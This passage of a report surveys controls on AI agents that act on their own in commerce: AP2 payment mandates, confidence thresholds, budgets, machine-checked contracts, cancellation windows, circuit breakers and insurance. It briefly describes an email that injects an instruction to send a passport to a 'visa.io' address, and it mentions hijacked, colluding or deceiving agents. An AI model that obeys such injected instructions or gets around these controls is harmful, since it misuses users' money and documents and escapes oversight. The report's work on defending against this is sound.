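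Short expiry times matter because it is hard to cancel a signed credential once many organisations might accept it, a problem Reid and colleagues describe with agents' identity credentials. In the server purchase, a mandate lasting the whole negotiation could have kept the mistaken $20,000 limit in force to the end. If the agent had needed a new mandate each morning, it would have received the corrected limit.

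Some conditions are too vague for software to check, such as being close to the main stage, which the user in Google's example also wants. AP2 lets a seller who is unsure about a condition ask the user to approve the order, though a seller who wants the sale has little reason to ask. When a seller does ask, the user has to approve that order individually despite the standing mandate.

AP2 has other gaps. In one version, the agent's provider signs the mandate for the user, so the seller has to trust the provider's word that the user agreed. AP2 also forbids an agent from using an open mandate for a second purchase unless the seller or payment company has rejected the first. It makes the shopping agent responsible for following this rule, although it treats that agent as a potential attacker. It would be safer for the company that supplies the card details to record which mandates an agent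 has used.

AP2 has competitors. Reid and colleagues report that Visa and Stripe have launched agent payment products similar to Mastercard's. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, is developing a way for everyone involved in a card payment to see what the consumer authorised. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win.

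Members from rival companies Mastercard and Visa chair a FIDO Alliance working group that is building specifications from AP2 and from Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes that work as still in progress. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reports a similar effort by the three companies in its title. Until these efforts succeed, a limit that a user signs under one protocol may have no effect at a shop that uses another.

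AP2's *Agent Authorization* notes that the mandate model could apply beyond shopping. A passenger might authorise an agent to file claims of up to $500 against one airline, for flights on an attached list. The list would stop the agent from claiming for a flight the passenger never boarded.

### When should the agent stop and ask?

An agent with a mandate also needs to know what to do when an action is near or beyond the mandate's limits. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes a "delegation envelope" for this. The agent acts freely within limits its organisation has approved, asks when an action is at the boundary, and either passes the decision to a person or does nothing when an action is outside the limits.

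An action falls inside the envelope if the agent understands the task, uses permitted information, follows a permitted method and has the authority to act. In Armesto and Kolb's example, an agent rebooks an employee's trip after a meeting moves. It may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than 200. It asks first if the increase is close to that cap, and it can't change an international trip without approval.

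The condition about information can catch mistakes that a price cap misses. If the agent relies on an outdated travel policy to choose a flight, the booking isn't authorised even if the fare is within the limit.

An agent usually can't be certain that it meets all four conditions, so the envelope also sets a required level of confidence. An agent may take action *a* if

Pr(*a* meets all four conditions) ≥ α(R(*a*))

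Here R(*a*) is the severity of the action and α is the required confidence, which never falls as severity rises. Armesto and Kolb leave the exact numbers to the organisation. One way to choose them is to compare the expected loss from acting with the cost of asking. If asking costs $5 and the person always answers correctly, the agent should act alone only when the chance of a mistake times its cost is below $5:

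| Cost of a mistake | Confidence the agent needs |
|---|---|
| $50 | 90% |
| $500 | 99% |
| $50,000 | 99.99% |

The last row is hard to apply in practice. To show with 95% confidence that an agent errs less than once in 10,000 decisions, a company would need about 30,000 decisions in a row without a mistake, and few companies make that many $50,000 purchases. An agent that reports 99.99% confidence might be right only 99% of the time, and nobody would know until it made a mistake. For severe actions, a fixed limit that doesn't depend on the agent's confidence is safer.

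Armesto and Kolb present the envelope as a conceptual framework and report no test of it. Companies already use many of its parts, such as spending limits and approval queues. The unusual part is treating a weak source or a forbidden method as a reason to stop, even when the agent's answer is right.

### Counting the total

Small purchases can add up to a large total, so Armesto and Kolb say a sequence of actions needs its own limits, including one on cumulative risk.

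In payments, the simplest such limit is a cap on total spending. AP2's *Payment Mandate* includes both a range for each payment and a budget for all the payments an agent makes under one mandate. Suppose an agent may spend up to $5,000 at a time and is trying to buy $60,000 of servers. It could stay within the per-payment limit by placing twelve orders of $5,000. If it also has a monthly budget of $10,000, the software refuses the third order, or the 101st if the agent splits the purchase into orders of $100.

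Checking a budget is harder than checking a price, because the checker needs a record of earlier payments. A shop that sees only its own sale can't tell whether the agent has already spent the money elsewhere. Farigate's software, which checks agents' actions, records AP2's budget limits but doesn't yet enforce them, so a company could mistakenly believe its limit is being enforced.

The payment provider Dakota counts scheduled payments against the budget for the period in which they fall due. An agent that has spent $8,000 of a $10,000 budget and scheduled another $1,500 for later in the same period has $500 left, not $2,000.

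The other gap appeared when a customer changed a limit. Dakota's *Amend a mandate* explains that the customer previously had to cancel the old mandate and create another, which reset the agent's recorded spending to zero. If an agent had spent $9,000 and its manager raised the monthly limit from $10,000 to $12,000, it could spend another $12,000, for a total of $21,000. An early-access feature now carries the recorded spending over to the new limit, so the agent would have $3,000 left.

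The cap also has to apply to total spending across every mandate, every copy of the agent and every payment system the company uses. If three payment systems each have a $10,000 budget, an agent can spend $30,000. A cap limits how much an agent can waste, but the agent can still spend $10,000 on the wrong servers without exceeding it.

### Proof before payment

A budget is easy to check if the agent knows exactly what each purchase will cost. It's harder if a hotel may add fees later or prices change while the agent is deciding. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes requiring the agent to prove, before each action, that the action can't break the contract.

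Both sides first sign a contract written precisely enough for a computer to check. The agent then runs inside a program called the Airlock, which is its only way to act on the outside world. The Airlock also holds anything the contract protects, such as money or a passport. For each action, the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove. The agent supplies the proof, and the Airlock performs the action only if the proof is correct. If it isn't, the agent can correct the proof or try something else.

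Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is hard, much as a finished sudoku is easier to check than to solve. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, a method from the 1990s in which a program comes with a proof that it's safe to run.

In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three hotel nights and get a visa. The trip can cost at most €2,000 including fees, each hotel needs a rating of at least 7 out of 10, and the passport may go only to the consulate. The Airlock also holds the agency's €300 fee.

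The agent books the Hotel Aurora for €900. Suppose it then tries these bookings for the other two nights:

| Booking | Most it could cost | Total committed if it goes ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night 1 | €900 | €900 | Booked |
| Night 2 | €750 | €1,650 | Booked |
| Night 3, first attempt | €400 | €2,050 | Refused |
| Night 3, second attempt | €340 | €1,990 | Booked |

No proof exists for the €400 booking, because it would break the budget. If the last hotel could add a €20 tax to its €340 price, the Airlock would refuse that booking too, since the total might reach €2,010. The agent has to show that the budget holds in every outcome the booking system's description allows, so the family doesn't need to set a limit for each night.

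The Airlock also protects the family from a hijacked agent. In the example, an email tells the agent to send the passport to an address at "visa.io". The Airlock blocks the attempt because the address isn't the consulate's. This doesn't depend on detecting the trick, whereas a tired reviewer might have thought the address looked official.

The agency gets some protection as well. Once its agent proves that it has booked all three nights and obtained the visa, the Airlock pays the €300 without asking the family, so they can't withhold it. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back.

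Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the terms hold throughout, even if the agent is malicious. The proof assumes that the Airlock works properly and that the descriptions of the outside systems are accurate. If a hotel charges more than its booking system's description allows, the family can exceed its budget even though every proof was correct.

The Airlock can't check whether the terms were wise. In the example, one hotel pays the agency a commission. If that hotel were rated 7, the agent could spend €1,990 there even if an equally good hotel cost €1,200, because the family set a maximum price but didn't ask for a good price. The ratings come from an AI model that both sides agreed to trust, so flattering photographs might earn a poor hotel an 8.

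This design is at an early stage and covers one agent under one contract. It's best suited to frequent, well-defined work, such as travel bookings and routine payments, because people can reuse a carefully written contract. It would be much less useful for deciding whether a lawsuit has merit. Someone still has to approve the contract, but one good decision then covers many actions.

### Making acts reversible

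Another approach lets the agent act but makes the result easier to undo. Reid and colleagues propose mandatory delays, clearance periods and cancellation windows. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds rollbacks and discusses escrow as a way to enforce promises between agents.

| Measure | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory delay | The agent decides now, but its order reaches the market later | Errors that nobody notices during the delay |
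| Clearance period | The agents agree, but the deal takes effect only after a pause | The same |
| Cancellation window | The deal takes effect at once, but a party can withdraw for a fixed time | Harm that happens before the withdrawal |
| Escrow | A third party holds the payment until the seller has done the work | A bad price or the wrong product |
| Rollback | Somebody reverses a completed act | Physical harm and leaked data |

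A clearance period gives a manager the same chance to review a deal as sign-off does, but if the manager doesn't respond, the deal goes through instead of being blocked. That is fine for a $500 order of printer paper but risky for a deal on an office building.

The other side often pays for the delay. Suppose a seller gives a buyer two days to cancel a $20,000 order, and the market price has a one in five chance of falling by $1,000 in that time. If it falls, the buyer cancels and orders elsewhere at the lower price. The window costs the seller $200 on average, so the seller will probably refuse it or charge about $200 more.

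Whether the window is worth $200 to the buyer depends on how often its agent makes mistakes. If one order in 100 is a $15,000 mistake and the buyer would notice half of them in time, the window saves an average of $75 per order. If one order in 20 is such a mistake, it saves $375.

The seller might accept a cancellation window if a buyer who cancels has to cover any fall in the price. A buyer would then gain nothing by cancelling to get a lower price elsewhere, but a buyer whose agent had ordered 400 servers instead of 40 would still have good reason to cancel.

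Chan and colleagues expect merchants to resist rollbacks, partly because frequent reversals make demand hard to predict. They describe a narrower version in which a deal is reversible only if an independent third party finds that one agent tricked the other into ignoring its safeguards. Sellers could accept this more easily, since a change in price wouldn't be grounds for reversal, but it wouldn't help a buyer whose agent misread the order.

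If merchants still refuse, governments can require some reversals, as US law does by letting consumers dispute fraudulent credit card charges. But Chan and colleagues warn that easy rollbacks could make developers and users less careful, because somebody else would bear the losses from their mistakes. Charging users a premium, or making them pay part of each loss, would reduce this carelessness.

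Escrow has a more predictable cost. If a seller waits 30 days for $100,000 and borrows at 8% a year, the wait costs about $660, plus whatever the escrow company charges. Private companies already offer escrow. Buyers have a reason to use it because the seller can't take the money and disappear, and sellers do because they know the money is there.

None of these measures helps once confidential data has left the company. To prevent leaks, Reid and colleagues suggest that the agent work only with placeholders, such as "customer ID", so that it never has the real values and can't send them to a supplier. Separate software then fills in those values, and only in fields that the recipient is allowed to see.

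### Circuit breakers for agents

Thousands of agents can cause a problem by making the same sensible decision. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, many households use agents to find cheaper energy. One company cuts its price slightly, and a large share of the agents switch to it. The sudden demand leads the company to raise its price, so the agents move together to the next-cheapest company, which does the same. Each switch costs little and is reasonable, so a person approving them one at a time wouldn't see the problem.

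An energy marketplace could use a circuit breaker with several levels, as stock exchanges do. If 500 households normally switch every hour, the marketplace might delay switches by a day when the hourly number reaches 2,000, and temporarily stop new ones at 10,000. Software can apply the limits immediately, giving people time to find out what happened.

A pause could also protect expensive companies from competition. If a company has cut its price because it can supply energy more cheaply, a pause leaves households paying more than they need to. A breaker triggered by customers repeatedly switching back and forth would do less damage than one triggered by any sudden rush to switch.

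Circuit breakers are even harder to use against collusion. Reid and colleagues suggest that marketplaces look for sellers whose prices move together, and suspend their agents if the pattern looks like collusion. But prices can move together without collusion, as they do at petrol stations when oil becomes more expensive, so the pattern is a better reason to investigate sellers than to suspend their agents automatically.

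A circuit breaker works only if somebody has the power to stop the agents. A company can limit its own agents, and a marketplace can pause trading on its own platform, but agents may move to another platform. Reid and colleagues note that nobody has brought platform operators together to create a shared way of stopping agents. It's also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it stopped everyone's agents and caused losses.

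### Liability and insurance

Liability works best as a substitute for approval when the victim can identify the company responsible, prove what happened and collect damages, and when the company could have prevented the harm.

Finding the company may be hard. Reid and colleagues report that researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Chan and colleagues suggest linking each agent to a legally responsible person or company, much as a number plate links a car to its driver. The other side might not see the name, but a court could obtain it.

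Proving what agents did is harder when each company keeps its own records. Reid and colleagues recommend that each company sign its record. The signature would stop the company from later giving a different account, but it wouldn't show that the record was true.

Liability also fails when no one company causes much of the harm. If thousands of agents together destabilise a market, each may have acted reasonably. A small company may also be unable to pay for a large mistake, though insurance can help.

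Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of losing $50,000 through an agent's mistake. Each company's expected loss is $500 a year, so an insurer would charge somewhat more than $500. The insurer can expect about ten claims a year and, if the mistakes are independent, will rarely see more than twenty. Making each company pay the first $5,000 of a loss would give it a reason to be careful. The insurer could also charge less to companies that use a spending cap.

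Insurance works much less well if all 1,000 companies use the same model and it fails everywhere at once. The insurer might then pay nothing for decades and suddenly owe $50 million. The average payout is the same, but the insurer needs far larger reserves, or it will limit how much it pays for any one failure. Such a limit could leave companies without adequate cover when the model they share fails.

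Insurance also can't make a patient's leaked medical records private again. It's unlikely to cover a deliberate, illegal counter-attack, and it does little for customers who never learn they paid too much.

### Five situations compared

A company can combine these measures, for example by giving an agent a monthly budget, using escrow for new suppliers and asking a manager to approve anything above $50,000. The ratings below treat each measure separately and assume it works as designed. For a cyber counter-attack, a mandate or machine-checked contract can be very simple, because it only has to keep the agent out of other people's systems.

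| Measure | Large contract | Price-setting | Bidding loop | Legal claim | Cyber counter-attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case sign-off | Good, if the reviewer can recognise a bad deal | Poor, because each price looks reasonable | Poor, because people are too slow | Good for large claims | Useful, but the reviewer may not know who the attacker is |
| Standing mandate with a total cap | Good for repeat purchases, weaker for unusual ones | Stops extreme prices but not collusion | Good, because bidding stops at the cap | Good for small, similar claims | Good, if it bans them |
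| Machine-checked contract | Good, if the terms are precise and wise | Stops extreme prices but not collusion | Good, if it includes a budget | Poor, because merit is hard to define | Good, if the agent has no other way out |
| Cancellation, escrow or rollback | Good, if the other side agrees | Little use, because sellers can already change prices | Good, if the market can cancel trades | Partial, because the other side has already paid to respond | Poor, because the damage may be permanent |
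| Circuit breaker | Little use for a single deal | Stops sudden jumps but not steadily high prices | Very good | Stops mass filing but not one bad claim | Limits repeated attacks but not the first |
| Liability and insurance | Good between solvent companies | Weak, because customers rarely notice or can prove the harm | Pays for some losses afterwards | Good, if the loser pays and can be found | Weak, especially across borders |
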